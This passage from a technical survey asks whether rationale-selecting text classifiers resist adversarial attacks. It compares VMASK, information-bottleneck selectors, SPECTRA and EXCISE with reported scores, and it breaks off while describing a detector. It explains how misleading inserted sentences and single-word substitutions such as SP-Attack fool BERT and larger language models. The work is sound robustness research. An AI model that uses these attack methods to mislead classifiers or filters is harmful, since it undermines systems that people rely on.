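E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β · Σⱼ KL(p(mⱼ | x) ‖ Bernoulli(π))

The first term is the expected prediction loss over masks m drawn from the selector. In the second, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares each sentence's keep probability with a sparse prior π, which is the share of sentences that the designer expects to be needed. For a single sentence with keep probability p, the penalty is

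p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2, the penalty is zero at a keep probability of 0.2, rises to 0.22 at 0.5 and reaches 1.15 at 0.9. A sentence therefore gets a high keep probability only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. VMASK's entropy term is the same penalty with π = 0.5, apart from a constant. Under the sparse prior, the keep probability of a useless sentence settles at π instead of 0.5.

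That is still above zero, but it no longer matters at test time, when the model ranks the sentences by keep probability, keeps the top share π and drops the rest. With π = 0.2, the predictor gets four sentences from a text of 20. This hard mask is contextual because the selector, a BERT network, processes the whole document. It forms a vector for each sentence from the sentence's first and last tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns that vector into a probability. Changing one sentence can therefore change the scores of all the others.

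The sparse prior controls the length of the rationale better than the usual penalty on the number of kept sentences. On a set of yes-or-no questions with a target of 20%, a model trained with that penalty kept 4% of the sentences on average, while the information-bottleneck selector kept 22%.

Paranjape and colleagues also measured how much the selection lowers the score when nobody is attacking. On a fact-checking task, their model scored 84.7, compared with 89.5 for a BERT model given the full text. On long film reviews, it scored 84.0 compared with 91.0, even though the selector kept 40% of the sentences. Training with human rationales for a quarter of the examples raised the fact-checking score to 88.8 but the film-review score only to 85.4. These results fall short of premise 4, that the kept text is enough to get the label right, and any gain in robustness has to make up for the lower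 scores first.

### SPECTRA

Both methods above draw random masks during training. Guerreiro and Martins removed the randomness by treating the mask as the solution to an optimisation problem. SPECTRA's selector, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, gives each word a score sᵢ. The mask is then the list of values zᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximises

Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

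subject to a budget: the values may not add up to more than a set share of the text's length. The first sum favours high-scoring words. The second adds a small bonus rᵢ for keeping two neighbours together, so that the rationale contains phrases as well as isolated words.

The squared term makes the mask trainable. Suppose "funny", "superb" and "slow" have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the budget is one word, and there is no bonus for neighbours. Without the squared term, the best mask is 1, 0, 0, and a slightly higher score for "superb" doesn't change it. With the squared term, the best mask is 0.65, 0.35, 0. If the score for "superb" rises to 0.62, its mask value rises to 0.36 and the one for "funny" falls to 0.64, so the gradient is nonzero. "Slow" still gets exactly zero, which a Gumbel-softmax value can only approach.

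At test time, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by a temperature of 0.001. The scores in the example become 900, 600 and 200, and the mask becomes 1, 0, 0. SPECTRA's test-time mask is therefore hard, except when words nearly tie for the last place in the budget. It is also contextual, because the recurrent network processes the whole text and because the budget makes each word's selection depend on the other words' scores.

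With 20% of the words, SPECTRA scored 0.90 on IMDB reviews, the same as a comparable full-text model, and its five training runs all scored between 0.89 and 0.90. On one-sentence film reviews, it scored 0.80, against 0.83 for full text. On hotel reviews, with 15% of the words, it scored 0.91, against 0.87 for full text.

The right budget depends on text length. When Guerreiro and Martins cut the budget to 2% of the words, the score on IMDB barely changed, at 0.891, because 2% of a long review is still about five words. On the one-sentence reviews, where 2% is less than one word, the score fell to 0.578.

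The three methods differ in ways that matter for the security argument:

| | VMASK | Information-bottleneck selector | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask type | Word-wise | Contextual | Contextual |
| Usual unit | Word | Sentence | Word |
| How training gets a gradient | Gumbel-softmax | Gumbel-softmax | Smooth optimisation, no sampling |
| Mask at test time | Soft: each word's average mask value | Hard: top share π | Almost always hard, within a budget |

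None of the three methods satisfies the theorem, which needs a mask that is both word-wise (independent of context) and hard (removing words entirely). VMASK's mask is word-wise, but it lets every word through at some strength. The other two methods remove words, but they use context to choose which ones. Later sections report the results of attacks on all three kinds of model.

### A selector built for speed

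An older design does satisfy the theorem, although it was designed to save computing time. *Robust Text Classifier on Test-Time Budgets* (Parvez, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a fast selector in front of a slower classifier so that the classifier has fewer words to process. "Robust" in the title means accurate at different selection budgets, and the experiments include no attacks.

One of their selectors gives each word a keep probability calculated from its vector, much as VMASK does. The other starts from a linear classifier that assigns one weight to every word in the vocabulary and is trained with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. This selector keeps the words with non-zero weights and drops all others, regardless of context. It also passes on the kept words without blanks between them, so the guarantee extends to inserted text if every inserted word has a weight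 of zero.

The guarantee is of little use if the selector keeps nearly every word. In one reported setting, the linear selector kept 97% of the words in news stories. On Yelp reviews it kept 55%, but accuracy with an ordinary classifier fell from 66.5% to 59.7%, partly because a classifier trained on whole sentences performs poorly on fragments. Parvez and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on the output of several selectors with different budgets, which raised Yelp accuracy to 64.8%.

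### Selectors on pretrained language models

Most early selectors were small recurrent networks. Replacing them with a pretrained model such as BERT often made the rationales worse, though it should have improved them. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the two on the aroma of beers. With Lei and colleagues' design, the overlap between the model's rationales and human ones was 41.8 for a one-layer recurrent network and 32.0 for BERT. Of four later designs meant to improve on the original, the three with results for both networks also scored lower with BERT.

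Yuan and colleagues blame the way BERT mixes information across words, which makes the vectors within a text so alike by the last layer that the selector has difficulty separating evidence from filler. On 47.7% of the test reviews, the BERT model predicted the right label from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the human one and was at least 30% punctuation and function words. Training rewards these poor selections because the predicted label is correct, so more training doesn't necessarily help.

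To fix this, they divide a single BERT network between the two jobs. The first seven of its twelve layers choose the words, discarding some along the way, and the remaining five predict the label. During training, an additional loss compares predictions from the rationale with predictions from the full text. When the model kept a tenth of the words, overlap with human rationales on aroma rose from 32.0 to 64.0.

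Rationales that are better in this sense may be less isolated from the dropped words. The paper describes the predictor's input as the selected text, but its pruning step applies the mask to vectors that several layers have already mixed. If the later layers continue from those vectors, as the division of one network suggests, the vector for a kept word such as "superb" also carries information about the dropped words around it. Premise 1 would then fail even with a perfectly hard mask.

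Dai and Goebel avoid this leak by using two separate BERT networks. The first scores every token in context. A straight-through mask then replaces the vectors of dropped tokens with zeros before the second network mixes information across tokens, and a penalty holds the number of kept tokens near a target, such as 10% of a 256-token review. The training difficulty remains, especially for small networks. One small model mislabelled a film review because the text also criticised a television adaptation. Training the small model to imitate a larger model's keep probabilities and label probabilities improved its accuracy and corrected that error. The larger model still has to learn its selections from labels alone.

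*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) avoids the joint training. A single network labels the unaltered text and also outputs a soft mask for each possible label. To train the masks, the method blends low-scoring words towards an uninformative filler vector, runs the blended text through the same network, and checks that the network still predicts the label. It then checks that the label's probability falls when the high-scoring words are blended out instead. These checks train only the masks, so the classifier never has to adapt to fragments.

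This removes the sampling and the circular dependence between selector and predictor, and accuracy no longer suffers. On long film reviews, the network scored 0.975 for classification, compared with 0.930 for a two-part model in the style of Lei and colleagues and 0.965 for a standard classifier. Its rationales also overlapped more with human ones than the two-part model's did. But the mask only explains the label and doesn't restrict the classifier's input. An attacker who edits a word outside the rationale is still editing text that the classifier uses, so the security argument doesn't apply to this model.

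## Text added to the input

A selector must drop the inserted text and keep the original evidence to withstand an insertion attack. Chen and colleagues measured how often ordinary selectors do this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained selectors to do it in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

### Five tasks and three kinds of inserted text

Chen and colleagues rebuilt the information-bottleneck selector and SPECTRA using two BERT networks for each, one to select and one to predict. They compared both with a single BERT given the whole input. None of these models was trained on attacked inputs.

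On three of the tasks, the selectors kept or dropped whole sentences. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. In SQuAD, which is not a classification task, it finds the answer to a question in a paragraph and is scored by F1 overlap with the correct answer. On the other two tasks, the selectors kept or dropped individual words. In Beer, the model decides whether a review is positive about a beer's appearance, and in Hotel, whether a review is positive about a hotel's cleanliness.

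Chen and colleagues first inserted strings of random words, then random sentences from Wikipedia. Either kind lowered every model's score by only about one or two points, including the model that read the whole input. BERT could already ignore most irrelevant text, so a selector had little to improve.

Their third kind of sentence was misleading. For tasks with a question or claim, they added an altered copy of it, changing "Jennifer Lopez was married" to "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For reviews, they added praise or criticism of an unrelated object, always opposite to the correct label, as in the sentence about tea. They wrote these sentences without querying the models, so the scores below measure performance on a fixed test, not against an attacker who searches for a model's weaknesses. They left out gradient-based attacks because these "would probably break all models".

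### Smaller drops, mixed accuracy

Each cell gives the score on clean texts, the score under the misleading attack, and the drop in brackets. The attacked scores are averages over insertion at the start and at the end. Because of rounding, some drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores shown.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full-text model | Information-bottleneck selector | SPECTRA |
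|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) |
| SQuAD | 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) |
| Beer | 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) |
| Hotel | 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) |

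Chen and colleagues sum up the comparison by the drop in accuracy, and by that measure the selectors were more robust on four of the five tasks. The results are more mixed for accuracy under attack. The information-bottleneck selector was far more accurate on Beer and about five points more accurate on FEVER, roughly tied on MultiRC, and less accurate on SQuAD and Hotel. SPECTRA was clearly more accurate only on Beer.

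On Beer, selecting words made the classifier more robust, as the security argument predicts. With the added text, the full-text model's accuracy fell to 59.5%, below the 68.9% from always predicting the more common label. The information-bottleneck selector passed only a tenth of the words to the classifier and reached 88.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

On SQuAD, the same selector lost fewer points than the full-text model but finished 2.6 points behind it, because it had started about ten points lower. The tiny drops on MultiRC are also partly due to low starting scores. Always giving the more common answer there would be right 54.8% of the time, so a selector's clean accuracy of 63.8% had little room to fall.

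### "My car is very filthy"

The worst failure in the study was on the Hotel data, where SPECTRA was barely better than chance under attack, while the full-text model still labelled 79.3% of the reviews correctly. In one example, the attack added "My car is very filthy." to a review that called the room small but clean, the breakfast fantastic and the staff friendly, and the selecting model labelled the review negative.

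To find the cause, Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" and counted how often the information-bottleneck selector kept the adjective. It kept "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. On the Beer dataset, it kept "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

The selector processes the whole text, so it could have used the word "car" to reject the sentence. It probably didn't because "dirty" in a hotel review nearly always describes the hotel, so training doesn't require the selector to check which noun the adjective goes with. In beer reviews, a selector for appearance has to learn what each opinion is about, because one review may praise the appearance and criticise the taste. Even so, the selector's accuracy fell to 83.1% when the inserted sentence used words about appearance, calling a carpet "really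 ugly" or "really beautiful". The full-text model's accuracy fell to 61.6%.

The attack capture rate was a poor indicator of the failure on Hotel. It was only 18.4% for the information-bottleneck selector and 31.6% for SPECTRA, but it counts all words equally. A selector that keeps only "filthy" from the five-word attack "My car is very filthy" has a capture rate of 20%, even though "filthy" is the word that could change the label. Overlap with the human rationales also changed little, falling from 23.5 to 22.6, because the selector kept nearly all the evidence it had kept before and added one false piece.

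Dropping the rest of the sentence may have made things worse by removing "car", the only sign that "filthy" didn't describe the hotel. The full-text model still receives both words.

### Position and budget

On SQuAD, an attack sentence lowered the information-bottleneck selector's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1 when placed at the end of the paragraph, and to 40.9 when placed at the start. An attacker can choose the position, so 40.9 is a better guide to security than the average of 56.5.

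On FEVER and MultiRC, the attack capture rate fell for every model as the inserted sentence moved from the beginning of the passage towards the end. Chen and colleagues suspect that the selector learned a position bias from its training data, as full-text models also do.

The budget also makes the selector more vulnerable on SQuAD. The selector keeps 70% of the sentences, so it drops an inserted sentence only if that sentence ranks in the bottom 30%, which is unlikely for one built from the question. A smaller budget would exclude more attacks, but it could lower the selector's F1 on clean text, which was already ten points below the full-text model's.

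For FEVER, Chen and colleagues grouped the attacked texts by what the selector had kept. The table shows results for the information-bottleneck selector with the attack sentence at the start. The last column is for the same selector with the extra training described below.

| Kept by the selector | Share of texts | Accuracy | Share after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale and attack | 34.3% | 83.3% | 6.0% |
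| Human rationale only | 31.8% | 91.1% | 65.4% |
| Attack only | 22.0% | 73.6% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 12.0% | 77.7% | 25.4% |

The selector kept the attack sentence in 56% of the texts (the first and third rows combined). Accuracy was highest when it kept the evidence and dropped the attack. However, the four groups contain different texts, and those whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to classify, so the gap of nearly eight points between the first two rows can't be attributed entirely to the attack sentence.

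### Augmented rationale training

If most of the damage comes from attack text in the rationale, a selector should improve with practice at leaving foreign text out. Chen and colleagues' method, augmented rationale training, works as follows:

1. Take two random sentences from a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Insert them at random places in a training passage.
3. Add a penalty to the loss whenever the selector gives them a high probability of being kept.

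Although the method uses no examples of the attack, the information-bottleneck selector's accuracy under attack on FEVER rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its clean accuracy of 87.6%. The selector kept the attack sentence in 9% of texts, down from 56%. On MultiRC, accuracy under attack rose from 63.6% to 65.5%.

Training on random sentences helped against sentences modelled on the claim, which is surprising because random sentences had done almost no harm. The selector may have learned to check whether a sentence belongs in its passage, as well as whether it resembles the claim. For example, a sentence about Jason Bourne does not belong in a biography of Jennifer Lopez.

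Learning to recognise added text seems to help a model more when it can then delete that text. Chen and colleagues trained a full-text model to mark the human rationale as a side task, while the model still used the entire passage for its prediction. This raised its accuracy under attack on FEVER by only 1.6 points, from 77.1% to 78.7%. A selector trained on the same rationales gained 4.7 points, from 81.4% to 86.1%.

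Chen and colleagues report these gains only for FEVER and MultiRC. On Hotel, selectors were vulnerable to a single adjective that looked exactly like real evidence, and training on Wikipedia sentences may not teach a selector to reject it.

### Training on the attack itself

Zhang and colleagues gave the selector more direct supervision by training it on attacked texts with the attack marked. They created the attacks with a fully automated version of AddSent. For the claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000", the program generates the attack sentence "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" and inserts it at a random point in the passage.

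Their selecting model minimises

L(ŷ, y) + λ₁ · L(r̂, r) + λ₂ · ‖r̂‖

where y is the correct label, ŷ the predicted one, r̂ the selector's mask and r a target mask. L is cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss. The first term therefore rewards correct labels, the second rewards masks that match the target, and the third discourages long rationales. Zhang and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and tried values of λ₂ from 0 to 0.3. The mask is soft in training and hard at test time, and the predictor always receives the claim or question in full.

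The important choice is the target mask r. In one version, it is 0 for each attack token and 1 for every other token. Other versions use human rationales as the target, with or without attacked texts in the training set. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained full-text models on clean texts alone and, as forms of adversarial training, on clean texts plus either one or ten attacked copies of each.

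They ran every experiment with both BERT and RoBERTa, a larger network of the same type. The table gives scores on attacked texts, BERT first and RoBERTa second. The SQuAD test used attack sentences that people had rewritten and approved.

| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, clean texts only | 62.6 / 76.5 | 78.9 / 83.0 | 62.8 / 81.0 |
| Full text, one attacked copy | 61.6 / 82.9 | 84.8 / 92.7 | 80.4 / 90.4 |
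| Full text, ten attacked copies | 65.9 / 82.1 | 84.5 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 86.9 |
| Selector taught to drop the attack | 66.2 / 85.1 | 87.7 / 93.4 | 83.1 / 91.4 |

The selector trained to drop the attack beat the undefended full-text model by 10.4 points on average. On FEVER, it did as well on attacked texts as on clean ones. But adversarial training alone accounted for 8 of those 10.4 points, so the selector added about 2.4. It added the most for BERT on MultiRC (4.6 points) and the least for RoBERTa on FEVER (0.7 points), where it was not significantly different from the strongest full-text model.

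Selecting parts of the text did not improve results on SQuAD when the model was trained without attacks. A BERT selector trained this way reached an F1 of 62.0 on the human-rewritten sentences, compared with 62.8 for the plain full-text model. Chen and colleagues also found that selection didn't raise the SQuAD score under attack.

The SQuAD experiments also show how adversarial training can go wrong. An adversarially trained full-text BERT scored 93.3 on unedited attack sentences from the program but only 86.0 on clean paragraphs, because the attack had made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues explain that the program builds a false answer by altering the true one, for instance turning "Dallas Cowboys" into "Michigan Vikings", so the false answer reveals what kind of phrase to look for. Training on ten attacked copies raised the score on the unedited attacks to 95.9 but lowered the score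 on human-rewritten attacks from 80.4 to 78.0. The extra examples had taught the model more about patterns in the program's sentences than about ignoring misleading text.

The selector scored 88.3 on the program's sentences and 83.1 on the rewritten ones. It seems to have relied less on the accidental clue, presumably because its predictor seldom received the attack sentence.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The selecting models also have about twice as many parameters as the full-text ones. The defender in these experiments knows how the attacker will write the sentence and where it is in every training text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender may not have this knowledge, and they tested no other kind of attack.

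### Attack filters and short explanations

A selector can avoid attack text by keeping very little or by removing only what looks out of place. Zhang and colleagues' counts of what each selector kept show which it did. The ranges below cover BERT and RoBERTa on MultiRC and FEVER, and the last column compares accuracy under attack with an undefended full-text model's.

| Target for the selector | Attack tokens kept | Other tokens kept | Change in accuracy under attack |
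|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the attack | 0.2–6.0% | 95.8–98.4% | +3.6 to +10.4 points |
| Human rationales, clean texts only | 60.0–92.4% | 8.2–17.8% | −2.2 to +2.7 points |
| Human rationales, attacked texts included | 0.1–32.1% | 14.4–24.4% | +6.0 to +10.4 points |

The selectors in the first row are attack filters. They keep over 95% of the ordinary text, so their rationales reveal almost nothing about why the model chose a label. They can show which sentence the model discarded, which is useful but isn't what Lei and colleagues designed rationales to show. Contrary to the security argument, these models became safer while ignoring almost nothing except the attack.

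The selectors in the second row are much closer to the original idea, with short rationales modelled on what people consider evidence, but they gave no reliable protection. They dropped more than four-fifths of the ordinary text but kept most of the attack, and an attack token was roughly four to eleven times as likely to be kept as an ordinary one.

The third row combines short rationales with robustness. On FEVER, BERT kept about a quarter of the ordinary tokens and 0.5% of the attack tokens, and was 87.5% accurate under attack, almost the same as the filter's 87.7%. On MultiRC, it reached 69.4%, the best BERT result on that task, although RoBERTa did worse in this setup than as a filter. The second and third rows differ only in the attacked training texts, so the robustness came from those texts rather than from the short rationales.

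Short selections also caused errors. In one MultiRC example, the question is how many thank-you cards Susan sent, and the proposed answer is "5". In the passage, all five friends came to her party and she sent each of them a card. The attack added the sentence "6 thank-you cards did helen send." The BERT selector trained on human rationales and attacked texts left out the added sentence but also dropped the number of friends, so the predictor wrongly rejected the answer. Across MultiRC, this selector recovered 57.6% of the human rationale, compared with 98.6% for the filter.

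### Why human rationales don't protect

In both studies, selectors trained on human rationales kept most of the attack text, although it seems reasonable to expect the rationales to help. Annotators would never mark the sentence about Jason Bourne as evidence about Jennifer Lopez, so a selector that imitates them should leave it out.

Chen and colleagues compared the information-bottleneck selector with and without this supervision. On MultiRC, supervision raised the overlap with human rationales from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. On FEVER, with the attack at the start, the selector kept the attack sentence in 56% of texts without supervision and 88% with it.

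They conclude that supervision gives no guarantee of robustness and point out that the supervised selectors lost more accuracy under attack. The difference between the drops was 3.6 points on FEVER, 3.2 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD. Nearly all of it comes from higher clean scores:

| Task | Clean, without human rationales | Clean, with | Under attack, without | Under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
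| FEVER | 87.8 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 | 86.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

Supervision made the models better on clean texts and left them about as accurate as before under attack, except on FEVER, where it made them less robust. The selectors picked out more of the true evidence but also more of the false evidence, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

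Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how the attack sentence is made. To check whether Bayern Munich was founded in 2000, a reader needs the sentence in the passage that gives the club's founding date. Such evidence usually shares words and structure with the claim, so resemblance to the claim is a good cue for a selector to learn. An AddSent sentence also resembles the claim but is irrelevant to it. "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" may resemble the claim even more closely than the real evidence does.

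People reject the sentence at once because it is about another club. A selector trained on clean passages has rarely had to make that distinction, since most sentences about a founding date in a passage on Bayern Munich concern Bayern Munich. The human rationales show which sentences count as evidence but include no near misses, so a selector can match them well without learning to compare the names. Attacked texts supply those near misses. When Chen and colleagues trained the supervised selector with added Wikipedia sentences, the share of FEVER texts in which it kept the attack text fell from 88% to 30%.

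Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied models that generate free-text explanations instead of selecting words. Training on human-written explanations sometimes made these models rely less on misleading patterns in the data when there were few training examples, but tended to make them rely more on such patterns when there were many.

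### Later models

These results all come from networks that were small by the standards of their time. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' largest selecting model has 708 million. Later work has repeated parts of the comparison and examined related questions in larger models.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, repeated the test on FEVER and MultiRC with a smaller version of RoBERTa, placing the attack sentence at the start. They also proposed training the selector with a separate network that classifies each sentence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The selector learns to keep only the supporting sentences when the correct label is "supported", and only the contradicting ones when it is "refuted". The separate network requires human rationales for a tenth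 of the training texts.

The table gives the percentage of each model's clean F1 score that the attack removed, followed by the share of attack sentences that the selector kept.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 11.2% | 29.6% |
| Information-bottleneck selector | 12.0%, kept 100% | 4.9%, kept 93% |
| Selector trained on human rationales | 10.8%, kept 54.6% | 14.3%, kept 68.3% |
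| Selector trained on support and contradiction | 7.8%, kept 32.3% | 10.2%, kept 67.2% |

On FEVER, the information-bottleneck selector admitted every attack sentence and was no more robust than the full-text model. In Chen and colleagues' test, it had lost less than half as many points as the full-text model. On MultiRC, it kept 93% of the attack sentences but lost the fewest points. An attack sentence in the rationale evidently doesn't always mislead the predictor, so the capture rate can overstate the danger here, although it understated the danger on Hotel.

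Yeo and colleagues' new selector did best on FEVER, where its clean F1 of 92.6 was slightly above the full-text model's 91.8. This is good evidence that selection can help against inserted text without reducing accuracy. The selector's training target also depended on whether a sentence bears on the claim, which matters more than whether it looks similar. But the selector still let through a third of the attacks on FEVER and two-thirds on MultiRC.

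The problem persists in newer language models, which generate text instead of choosing from fixed labels. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that even irrelevant statements with no competing answer make such models less accurate. In their running example, a sentence about computers before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score the model gives to "Berlin". Chen and colleagues' BERT models lost only a point or two with random text added, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

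Kukreja and colleagues also tried to reduce the irrelevant sentence's effect by intervening inside the models. Stopping a block of middle layers from attending to the sentence at the answer position recovered almost none of the loss in the correct answer's score. Replacing those layers' outputs with the ones they produce without the sentence recovered 41–90% of it. By the time the model predicts an answer, the sentence has already affected other parts of the computation. A mask applied too late violates premise 1 of the security argument in the same way.

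Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, added misleading sentences to medical exam questions. Adding "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" to a question about a patient's blood cells made a model switch from the correct answer, smudge cells, to teardrop cells. A single misleading sentence lowered the scores of nine open-weight models by 19 to 32 points. The models had 8 to 27 billion parameters, and some were trained for medicine or for step-by-step reasoning. Hong and colleagues chose the sentences that most misled another large model, which makes their test harder than Chen and colleagues' fixed templates.

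Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not help. In one case, a model wrote that the parrot was a red herring and then used it as a clue. Having the model rewrite the question without irrelevant material before answering raised scores by 2.8 to 15 points, depending on the model.

EXCISE, their own method, works more like a selector. It blocks each sentence in turn, so that no later part of the text can draw on it, and finds the one whose absence most weakens the model's current answer. That sentence may be the attack or the key symptom, so EXCISE removes it only if the model's internal vectors show that it fits poorly with the rest of the case. The method needs no retraining and no examples marked with human rationales.

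EXCISE raised accuracy under attack by 16.7 to 22.8 points on three models. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 56.4%, compared with 63.4% on clean questions. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points, although one model lost 4 points on a second medical exam. Like Zhang and colleagues' most robust selectors, EXCISE filters the input but keeps nearly all of the text. Its check for fit should work well against irrelevant sentences, such as those about parrots or tea, but an attacker who knew about the check could try to write a misleading sentence that fits the case.

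## Replacing the important words

An inserted sentence leaves the original evidence in place, so a selector can in principle drop the insertion and keep all the evidence. But if a substitution attack changes the words that the selector keeps, premise 2 of the security argument fails and the mask gives no protection. How often that happens depends on which words attackers choose to replace.

### Which words attackers change

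Jin and colleagues found, on film reviews and two other tasks, that TextFooler lowers accuracy far less when it picks the same share of words at random instead of by influence. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | No attack | Random words replaced | Top-ranked words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
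| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |

Random replacement did 16–35% as much damage as ranked replacement, and some of that damage presumably came from influential words picked by chance.

A selector in front of the classifier makes the attacker's ranking of words more precise. If a hard word-wise mask passes only the kept words to the predictor, deleting a dropped word doesn't change the prediction, so that word scores zero. Any word with a nonzero score must have been kept, so the attacker can recover much of the rationale without seeing the mask. With a contextual mask, a dropped word can also get a nonzero score if deleting it changes the selection, but that makes it worth attacking too.

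The attacks also change so few words that a typical rationale could contain all of them. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews when attacking BERT, or about 13 words in an average-length review, while many selectors keep 10–20% of a text. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a similar share, 4.8%, for texts averaging 1,972 words.

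The words that influence a classification depend partly on the model. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one of three networks and gave them to the other two, which still labelled 75–90% of them correctly.

Which words an attack replaces also depends on the task. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) introduced the CLARE attack and found that 64% of its replacements in news stories were of nouns. This is unsurprising, since a few characteristic nouns often reveal a story's topic.

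In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) deleted words from film reviews instead of replacing them. They made 100 copies of each of 990 reviews, deleted ten random words from each copy, and ran the copies through a convolutional network (CNN), which classifies a text from short runs of neighbouring words. The deletions fooled the CNN in 12,873 of the 99,000 copies. Of those copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun, 77.5% at least one verb and 68.4% at least one adjective.

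Samadi and Sullivan conclude that the CNN is most vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs. But nouns are common, and if they made up just 16% of the words, ten random deletions would include at least one noun more than 80% of the time, even if losing a noun did no special harm. Without knowing how often the failed deletions also included nouns or verbs, we can't tell whether these words influence the CNN more or just appear more often.

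Samadi and Sullivan also trained a second network to recognise damaging deletions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. On Yelp reviews, deleting 5% of words cut the CNN's accuracy from 92% to 55%, and deleting 15% cut accuracy to 15%. On IMDB, the lowest deletion rate did the most damage, with accuracy falling from 97% to 54% at a rate of 1% but only to 61% at 15%. Samadi and Sullivan infer that the choice of words matters more than their number. Their sampling may also have affected the results, because they kept the 100 most promising copies out of 10,000 made from 100 reviews, so a few reviews could dominate a result. Deleting a word can also change the correct label, so the experiment measures the influence of words better than the robustness of the classifier.

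Influential words are often not the ones a reader would call important. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) used a sentiment lexicon, a list of words such as "great" with positive or negative values, to check the words that people and attack programs had replaced. Only 16–23% of the replaced words had a sentiment value, and the share did not differ significantly between successful and failed attacks.

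An annotator who marks opinion words would therefore leave many of the attacked words unmarked. But a classifier restricted to opinion words would have different weak points, and an attacker who ranked the words again would find them, so this does not rescue premise 2 for a selector trained on human rationales.

### One changed word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks on BERT changed only one word. On film reviews, these one-word attacks made up 49% of TextFooler's successes and 66% of CLARE's. On news stories, they made up 17% and 39%.

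They then measured the power of the word that the attacker puts in. They define the flip capability of a word w as

κ(w) = (number of sentences that w can flip) / (number of sentences classified correctly)

where w can flip a sentence if putting it in place of some existing word makes the label wrong. For BERT on film reviews, 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 12.4% of the sentences, and the most powerful 0.1% of words could flip as many as 49.4%. These figures overstate the weakness, because κ ignores meaning. A classifier should change its output when "bad" replaces "good".

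Xu and colleagues' SP-Attack adds the missing check. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ in every position and, from the versions that flip the label, picks the one with the best combined score for fluency and closeness to the original. It succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of the film reviews and 82.7% of the news stories. Human judges found that 93% of the altered film reviews still deserved their original label, compared with 69% for TextFooler. Estimating κ requires the model's gradients, so Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who computes the list of powerful words and leaks it.

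SP-Attack is a problem for the security argument because the word it removes need not be important. Xu and colleagues found that the classifier repeatedly relabeled business stories as technology stories when "online" was added. If "online" replaces a filler word, the attacker has edited only a dropped word, as premise 2 requires. But a selector for news topics may well keep "online", and then premise 3 fails and the predictor receives false evidence. The theorem on word-wise masks excludes this case by requiring the mask to drop both the old word and the new one.

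Xu and colleagues defend the classifier without a selector, by adding single-word replacements to its training data. Many of these replacements are chosen with gradients to harm the classifier as much as possible. With this defence, SP-Attack's success rate against BERT fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on news stories, but only from 93.5% to 61.8% on film reviews. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than one point on both.

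### Detecting the altered words

If altered words have unusual influence, a defender can look for them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, by Tuck and Verma, describes a detector that runs alongside an unmodified classifier:

1. **Rank the words.** The detector computes how strongly the classifier's loss reacts to small changes in each word's vector.
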